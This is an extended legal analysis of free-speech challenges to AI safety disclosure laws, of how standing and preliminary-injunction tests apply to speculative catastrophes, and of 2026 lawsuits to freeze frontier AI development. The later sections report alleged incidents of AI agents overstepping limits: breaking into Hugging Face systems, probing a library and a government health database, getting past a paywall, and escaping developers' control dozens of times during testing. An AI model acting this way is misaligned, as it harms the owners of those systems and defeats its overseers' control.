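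California's supporters want the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer* instead. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief with 28 scholars and groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. It relies on *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit treated Oregon's required drug company reports as commercial speech even though they advertised nothing. The Knight Institute, a free speech group, also sided with the state, arguing that judges should be less strict when reviewing laws that promote accurate information about products, according to its page on *xAI v. Bonta* (2026).

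Appeals judges heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not ruled by 28 November, and Bernal had paused the rest of the case until it did.

A broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A narrow ruling for California would give those laws only limited support, because a developer knows what data it collected but can only estimate whether its next model could help someone make a weapon.

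### Compelled opinions about risk

The Ninth Circuit has been much harder on laws that require companies to give opinions. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California statute that made online businesses assess how their services might harm children and plan how to reduce the risks. The court held that the reports compelled businesses to give opinions on harmful content and were not commercial speech. It applied strict scrutiny and kept that part of the law on hold, reasoning that California could have used other means, such as educating parents and children or encouraging companies to offer filters.

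The state pointed out that the reports would go only to the attorney general and stay confidential. The judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the speech. Frontier safety laws also rely on confidential reports, so confidentiality alone will not protect those reporting requirements from First Amendment challenges.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), decided a few weeks later, the same court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The trial judge had upheld it, reasoning that a report is not controversial merely because it is "tied in some way to a controversial issue", according to California Insider's *Judge Hands Elon Musk’s X a Win in Lawsuit*. The appeals judges disagreed because the subjects were politically fraught and the state had chosen the categories. They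 suggested that a law could still require companies to publish their existing moderation policies.

A dispute among scientists can have the same effect as a political one. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn customers about carrying phones against the body, because the notice accurately described federal radiation guidelines. Later panels rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. When a harm is speculative, the state therefore has less proof that it is real, and the disclosure can also look less like a fact, which may lead the judge to demand more proof.

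### California's climate-risk reports

The Ninth Circuit's 9 November 2026 decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which concerned two California climate statutes, bears directly on SB 53. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covered about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

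The judges divided the duties according to what a company would have to say:

- Emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys are facts about its business that matter to investors. The court treated these disclosures as commercial speech and let California enforce the duty.
- Emissions from suppliers and customers are too remote from the company's own business. The court applied strict scrutiny and found the duty probably unconstitutional.
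- Climate-risk reports require predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and judgments about how climate change should influence business strategy. The court found SB 261 probably unconstitutional in its entirety.

The state's evidence mattered at each stage. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the judges relied on studies finding that companies required to report their own emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. California had no comparable evidence for suppliers' emissions. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the state also failed to show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled people.

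California had argued that SB 261 took no side. According to Mondaq, its lawyer said at the hearing that a company could report that the war in Ukraine threatened its supplies without expressing a view on the war. A company could also report that climate change posed no material risk to its business. The argument is reasonable, but the majority rejected it, saying that SB 261 made companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question". The majority therefore objected to the answer the state demanded as well as to the harm it wanted to prevent.

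The court also thought California could cut emissions by regulating them directly. Under this reasoning, a state may face stricter review for requiring disclosure, even if it chose disclosure because it burdens business less than a direct rule. California could reduce the speech problem by ordering developers to protect their models' weights instead of making them describe how they do so. But such an order could cost developers far more, which would strengthen their commerce claim.

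One judge dissented in part. The ruling decides only what California may enforce while the case continues, and either side could ask the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider it.

### How exposed each safety duty is

These decisions suggest a rough ranking of the duties in the three frontier safety laws.

| Duty | Closest comparison | Risk of losing a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a released model | Training-data summaries | Low |
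| Incident reports | A company's own emissions | Low |
| Outside audit in Illinois | Financial audits | Low for the audit, moderate for the published summary |
| Published safety framework | Content moderation policies in *X Corp.* | Moderate |
| Confidential summaries of internal-use risks | Reports on harm to children in *NetChoice* | High |
| Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 261 | High |

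An incident report describes something that has already happened in the developer's own systems. Governments have long required similar reports from airlines, drug companies and employers. A developer could object that one part of the definition requires a prediction, because it covers a model's deception only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The state could avoid this objection by requiring reports of every deception of a specified kind, but officials would then receive many trivial reports.

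The Illinois audit regulates conduct more than speech, because the developer must open its records and the auditor writes the opinion. Companies have long published audited accounts, but accountants have detailed standards for checking a company's profits, and AI safety auditors have few. An audit of whether a developer ran the tests it promised would be mostly factual. The developer would have a better argument against publishing an auditor's judgment of whether its safety measures were adequate.

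Much depends on whether a court sees the safety framework as an existing policy or a compelled one. SB 53 lets each developer set its own danger thresholds, and the major developers already used published frameworks to reassure customers. The *X Corp.* panel would probably allow a state to require publication of an existing policy. But SB 53 also requires a developer without a framework to write one, on topics the state chooses. A company that considers loss of control a fantasy would have to discuss how it manages that risk. California could respond that the company is free to explain why it thinks the risk is negligible, but a similar argument did not save SB 261.

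The risk assessments are more open to a First Amendment challenge because they are predictions about disasters that experts dispute. The state's best reply is that the assessments concern the developer's own product. SB 261 required companies to report how outside events might affect them, and the children's law made businesses judge whether content was harmful, but a developer assessing its model is closer to a drug company listing side effects. Investors and business customers also have an obvious interest in knowing whether a model might cause ruinous harm.

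That argument works better for models on sale than for models a developer uses only internally, because nobody buys the internal ones. A court might still call the internal summaries relevant to investors, but the link to a transaction is weaker, and investors would not see a confidential report. After *Sanchez* and *NetChoice*, a developer has a good chance of persuading a Ninth Circuit panel that strict scrutiny applies to both kinds of assessment.

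Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, so the state's difficulty under strict scrutiny would be showing that its law is necessary. A challenger would say that officials could test models themselves, or that the state could rely on the voluntary reports its own legislature had noted. California could reply that companies may omit embarrassing information from voluntary reports, and that officials can't test a model they don't know exists. The state would still lack evidence comparable to the 7% to 8% cut in emissions, since nobody has measured whether risk summaries prevent accidents.

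Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments. Applied to SB 53, this could mean requiring the results of specified tests, the safeguards in place and the number of hours that outside evaluators worked, without asking how dangerous the model is overall. Such a law would be easier to defend, but the public would learn less from it, because few readers can work out from a list of test scores whether a model might help someone start an epidemic.

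SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk raises a separate problem. States may punish a company that lies to its customers about a product's safety. But if a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that AI could never escape control, the statement would be an opinion on a public controversy, and a penalty for it would probably face strict scrutiny. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements reduces the problem, though a developer might still say less for fear of a lawsuit.

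These rankings rest mainly on Ninth Circuit decisions, which do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld Vermont's labels for lamps containing mercury under a lenient test, even though the labels did not correct any misleading advertising. In 2006 the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, rejected a state rule requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games qualified was a matter of opinion. New York's disclosure duties may therefore be the easiest to defend. California faces the least favourable precedents on speech, although it has the best answer to a commerce claim.

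## Injunctions before any catastrophe has happened

A judge reviewing SB 53 can rely on the California legislature's judgment that the danger deserved a law. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop five companies from developing more capable AI models. No American legislature has ordered such a halt, so a judge in a case like this has no statute to settle the matter and must compare the danger with the cost of stopping development. But the judge must first decide whether the plaintiffs have suffered an injury.

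### When a risk counts as an injury

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. Massachusetts had standing in its climate case partly because it had already lost land to the sea. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually have suffered no such loss.

The Supreme Court took a strict view of future injuries in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). A 2008 statute let the government intercept the messages of foreigners abroad, and lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who spoke to likely targets sued. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for five of the nine justices, held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". He listed five things the government would have to do before the plaintiffs were injured: target their contacts, use this statute instead of another power, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting messages, and catch a conversation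 that involved one of the plaintiffs.

Long chains like this make a harm look unlikely. Even if each step had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen only 33% of the time. But multiplying the steps of a single chain understates the risk when several routes lead to the same harm. If ten independent routes each have a 5% chance of causing it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. People suing over AI could describe many routes to disaster, although a route that runs through a company they have not sued would not help them.

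Alito conceded in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and the Court repeated that alternative in 2014. It has never said how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a very small risk as enough for standing in *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The Natural Resources Defense Council objected to a rule that let farmers keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. According to figures from an industry group that supported the rule, the rule gave each person a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of developing a nonfatal skin cancer. The judges at first dismissed the case for lack of standing. On rehearing, they found this risk sufficient because the council had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get cancer as a result of the rule. The council then lost on other grounds.

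The size of the group matters here. With 500,000 members and a risk of 1 in 200,000 each, the expected number of cancers is 2.5, and the chance that at least one member gets cancer is

1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92%

The judges could therefore be fairly sure that someone in the group would be hurt, even though nobody could say who. That inference holds only because each cancer is a separate event. If every member instead faced a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying in the same AI disaster, the expected number of deaths would still be 2.5, but the chance that anyone died would be only 1 in 200,000. Adding members to a group that sues over a single catastrophe therefore doesn't make it more likely that at least one of them will be hurt.

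The D.C. Circuit soon became stricter. In 2007 Public Citizen, a consumer group and one of the San Francisco plaintiffs, challenged a federal rule on tyre-pressure warnings. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that a plaintiff must show both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial probability of harm once that increase is included. Few people who fear a rare disaster could meet the second requirement. Public Citizen could not meet the test, and the court dismissed its case in 2008.

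*Baur v. Veneman* (2003), from the Second Circuit, is a more helpful precedent for plaintiffs. Michael Baur wanted the Department of Agriculture to ban meat from cattle too sick to stand, because they might carry BSE. Nobody had yet found the disease in American cattle. The court held that he had standing because even a moderate increase in the risk of a deadly disease can be enough, though it limited the ruling to food and drug safety. Officials found the first infected cow in the United States later in the month of the ruling. Baur could also show that the department itself took the danger seriously, whereas the man who sued over the Large Hadron Collider could not point to any scientific body that took his alleged danger seriously.

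### Groups that spend money on a danger

Advocacy groups often claim a different injury, the money and staff time they spend responding to a threat. The Supreme Court rejected such a claim in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged rules that made the drug mifepristone easier to obtain. The associations said they had paid for studies, petitions and public education at the expense of other work. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". He distinguished a 1982 case in which a landlord's employees had lied about vacant flats. Those lies had directly disrupted a housing group's counselling service, whereas the medical associations had chosen to campaign against the rules.

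California's state courts do not have to follow these federal limits. But since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice at issue. Before that, anyone could sue under the law on the public's behalf.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held unanimously that diverted staff time can meet this requirement. The doctors' association had spent 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy on out-of-network referrals. To qualify, an organization must be responding to a threat to its existing mission, and it may not count the cost of the lawsuit.

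Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits claim they diverted resources from planned work to deal with threatened harms from AI models. That claim would probably fail in federal court after *Hippocratic Medicine*, but it has a good chance under *Aetna*. The companies could answer that a group such as the Alliance for Secure AI exists to warn about AI, so it was doing its ordinary work. This argument is weaker against Public Citizen, which works on many other subjects. The companies could also ask California's judges to reconsider *Aetna*, because it drew on federal decisions that the U.S. Supreme Court has since read narrowly.

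The companies would find it hard to move the case to federal court. The complaint relies on state law, and federal law normally stops defendants from moving such a case when one of them is based in the state where the plaintiffs sued. Four of the five companies have their headquarters in California.

### How likely the harm must be

A plaintiff with standing still has to persuade the judge to issue an order. Since a trial may be years away, in practice the parties often argue over a preliminary injunction.

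Federal judges follow *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), in which environmental groups argued that the Navy's sonar training off southern California injured whales. The Ninth Circuit upheld restrictions on the training because there was a "possibility" of irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later payment could not repair. Chief Justice Roberts thought that standard too lenient. He wrote that plaintiffs must show that they are likely to win, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm before the case is decided, that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

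Roberts did not decide whether sonar would harm the whales, because he thought the Navy's need to train outweighed any such harm. The Navy said it had used sonar in those waters for 40 years without a documented injury. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the Navy's own assessment predicted more than 500 injuries. The majority therefore gave more weight to a military risk that nobody could quantify than to an environmental harm that the Navy had estimated.

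*Winter*'s requirement that irreparable harm be "likely" makes it hard to get an injunction against a rare disaster. A 10% chance that a million people die before the trial means 100,000 deaths on average, but a judge who read *Winter* literally would refuse the injunction because the deaths are unlikely. The same judge could grant one to prevent the near-certain death of a single person. Plaintiffs might argue that exposure to the risk is itself the harm and that the exposure is certain. If courts accepted this, however, every possible harm would count as likely, which would restore the "possibility" standard that *Winter* rejected.

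California's judges use a more flexible test, which the state supreme court applied in *Butt v. State of California* (1992). A school district near San Francisco had run out of money and planned to close its schools six weeks early. The court upheld an order requiring the state to keep them open. Under the test, a judge considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and how much each side would suffer before trial. A strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but the plaintiff must have at least some possibility of winning. A group that feared an enormous harm could therefore get an injunction on a doubtful legal claim if it had evidence that the harm might happen before trial.

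Judges have occasionally let the size of a possible disaster decide a case. In 1979 the federal government asked a court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed that danger against a ban on publication, which the First Amendment almost never allows. He granted the injunction because a mistake in the magazine's favour "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six months later other people published much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

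The San Francisco plaintiffs need a court to adopt Warren's reasoning, but they lack the support he had for it. In his case, the government was the plaintiff, senior officials testified to the danger, and an act of Congress expressly authorized injunctions against revealing nuclear secrets. The outcome also shows the weakness of an order that binds only one source of a danger.

### Posner's formula

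Judge Posner, whose book on catastrophes came later, set out the arithmetic of preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A maker of surgical staplers had tried to end its contract with a distributor, and the trial judge ordered it to keep supplying the staplers until trial. Posner upheld the order and wrote that a judge should grant an injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

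P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. The aim is to minimize the expected harm from a mistaken ruling. If a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning and would lose $1 million without the injunction, the left side is $600,000. If the injunction would cost the defendant $2 million, the right side is $800,000, and the judge should refuse.

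Posner called his formula a procedural counterpart to the Hand formula and said it only restated what courts already did. Judge Luther Swygert dissented, objecting that Posner's formula implied a precision judges do not have.

For an AI catastrophe, the harm to the plaintiff is itself uncertain. Let *q* be the amount by which the injunction would reduce the chance of a disaster before trial, and L the loss if the disaster happens. Hp is then q × L, and the judge should grant the injunction if

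q > ((1 − P) / P) × (Hd / L)

P and q are easy to confuse. P depends on the law and q on the technology, so a judge could be certain that AI is dangerous and still think the plaintiffs will probably lose.

The table is based on an assumed 20% chance that the plaintiffs will win. It compares a freeze, which costs the companies $100 billion before trial, with an order to monitor and isolate models during testing, which costs them $50 million. Both costs are invented for illustration.

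| Loss if the disaster happens | Cut in its probability needed to justify a freeze | Cut needed to justify a monitoring order |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Impossible (400 percentage points) | 0.2 points (1 in 500) |
| $1 trillion | 40 points | 0.02 points (1 in 5,000) |
| Death of all 8 billion people ($80,000 trillion) | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 400 million |

If the worst plausible disaster would cost $100 billion, no evidence could justify the freeze, because the plaintiffs' doubtful legal case makes the companies' losses count four times as much. If extinction is possible, even a tiny effect on the risk would justify the freeze. This gives the plaintiffs a strong reason to talk about extinction and the judge a strong reason to ask for evidence of a mechanism before doing the calculation. The monitoring order is much easier to justify than the freeze in every row of the table.

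A freeze would also delay benefits to people outside the case. Judges would normally count these losses when weighing the public interest, which would raise the figures in the middle column further.

In California, a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. The bond for a freeze of five large companies could be billions of dollars, far more than most nonprofits could pay.

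### Closing a waste site before it leaked

Plaintiffs who sue over a danger to the public often rely on nuisance, the law against activities that interfere with other people's health or property. Courts can sometimes stop a nuisance before it hurts anyone, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981).

SCA buried industrial chemicals, including PCBs, in trenches above an abandoned coal mine beside a small village. The state's environmental agency had approved the site. During a 104-day trial, the village's experts testified that the old mine tunnels might collapse, crack the clay around the trenches and let chemicals escape, or that chemicals might mix and explode. SCA's experts disagreed. The trial judge ordered the company to close the site and dig up and remove the waste.

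The Illinois Supreme Court upheld that order. It held that a court need not wait for an injury that is highly probable, and it thought the evidence met that standard. Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but wanted the required probability to fall as the possible harm becomes more severe. Geologists later found that chemicals had spread from the trenches much faster than the site's designers had predicted.

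The outcome of an AI case would probably depend on which of the two opinions the court followed. Nobody can show that a catastrophe from the next generation of models is highly probable, so the nonprofits would lose under the majority's rule. They would have a chance under Ryan's rule, which resembles Wright's reading of "endanger" in *Ethyl*. California courts don't have to follow either opinion.

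The remedy in *Wilsonville* also depended on the nature of the danger. SCA could move the chemicals to a safer place, and closing one badly chosen site did not end waste disposal in Illinois. In *Reserve Mining*, the judges gave the company time because an immediate closure would have been much more costly. Halting frontier AI development would cost far more than either closure.

### The suit to freeze frontier AI

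The San Francisco suit names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, and their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice and lets a judge stop a company that merely proposes to engage in one. Swenson reports that the groups accuse the companies of putting public health at risk and disrupting people's use of their property, including computers. Both accusations closely resemble California's statutory definition of a nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that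 the complaint lists five unlawful practices, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

The groups want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No defendant had responded in court by 13 November, and no ruling had been widely reported by early December.

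Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Amodei's 25% estimate and Musk's warning of "civilization destruction". The hearsay rule does not prevent the plaintiffs from using each company's statements against that company.

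The most useful of these statements may be Anthropic's statement to investors in November 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry may be able to cover. If nobody could pay for the damage, a later award of money would be worthless, and the harm would be irreparable even if most people survived. The statement does not show that the harm is likely, because companies list even remote dangers in investor documents to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

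The complaint also describes incidents that have already happened, including the intrusion into Hugging Face, an attempt to hack a university library in New Mexico, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a model getting past a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts. A judge could treat these as actual interference with other people's computers, so the plaintiffs do not rely entirely on predictions.

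But evidence of these incidents supports a narrower order than the one the plaintiffs want. A court could prevent similar intrusions by requiring better isolation and monitoring during tests. The argument for a complete freeze is probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, because it has to rely on the harms for which they have the least evidence, such as a permanent loss of control.

The companies have several other likely defences:

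- California's courts may decline to hear an unfair competition claim that would require them to settle complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. Deciding how capable AI may become fits that description well.
- The state's elected officials have already considered the danger. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the legislature then chose disclosure over a ban. SB 53 does not expressly permit the companies to build dangerous models, however, so it does not clearly protect them from older laws.
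- An injunction must tell the defendant what it may not do. "More capable" has no agreed measure, and a model may improve at medicine without improving at hacking.
- Developers elsewhere would continue, so the order might reduce the danger very little.

Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* also doubted that anyone could sue successfully before a disaster. Still, California judges have used the Unfair Competition Law to change an industry before trial. In 2020 a state appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction that barred Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as independent contractors. The judges in that case only had to apply a recently passed statute defining who counts as an employee, whereas no statute defines how powerful an AI model may be.

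### The attorney general's narrower case

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, separately sued OpenAI in the same court. Like them, he relied on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but he focused on the Hugging Face intrusion. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, without proper oversight, and that the company admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

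This approach avoids most of the difficulties with speculative harm. The attorney general does not have to prove a loss of money or property, and the state does not have to post a bond. If a public body shows that it will probably win such a case, California courts also presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. An order to fix a test environment is unlikely to cause harm that serious.

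OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's choice of defendant, but it would be an awkward argument in the nonprofits' case, because the nonprofits say the same thing about all five companies.

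Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. If he wins, the changes could also reduce the chance of a much larger accident, although he would not have had to prove how likely one was.

### xAI's failed request in Minnesota

Companies that ask a court to suspend a state law must meet the same tests for an injunction, and they can lose for lack of urgency. Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people by generating realistic images of intimate body parts not shown in the original picture. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, claiming the ban violated the First Amendment, and asked for emergency relief two days later.

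AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* recounts that the judge refused an immediate order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which the judge took as a sign that the harm was not immediate. The judge found no irreparable harm, and held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. The ruling did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

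The appeal has some merit, because a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. If the ban was probably unconstitutional, xAI's delay would be a weak reason to leave it in force. The judge who declined to block California's training-data law for xAI did at least consider the company's chance of winning.

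The harms were also easier to compare in Minnesota than they would be for a frontier safety law. People have already used nudification tools to humiliate others, so the judge did not need to predict anything. In a case about SB 53, the state would have to rely partly on disasters that have not happened. The state would still have an advantage, because courts generally accept that a state suffers some irreparable harm whenever a judge blocks one of its statutes.

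A developer seeking an injunction would point to its compliance costs as irreparable harm. Ordinary financial losses are not irreparable, because the losing side can repay them, but states are usually immune from claims for damages in federal court. Several courts therefore treat the cost of obeying an invalid state law as irreparable. The developer would have a stronger claim based on a safety audit it had to pay for than on a report it would have written anyway.

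Timing could matter as much as the size of those costs. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July. A developer that waited until the end of December to challenge them would have delayed longer than xAI did. But if it had sued too early, a judge might have said the harm was not yet imminent. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and a developer that has complied with it for eleven months would struggle to explain why it cannot wait for a trial.
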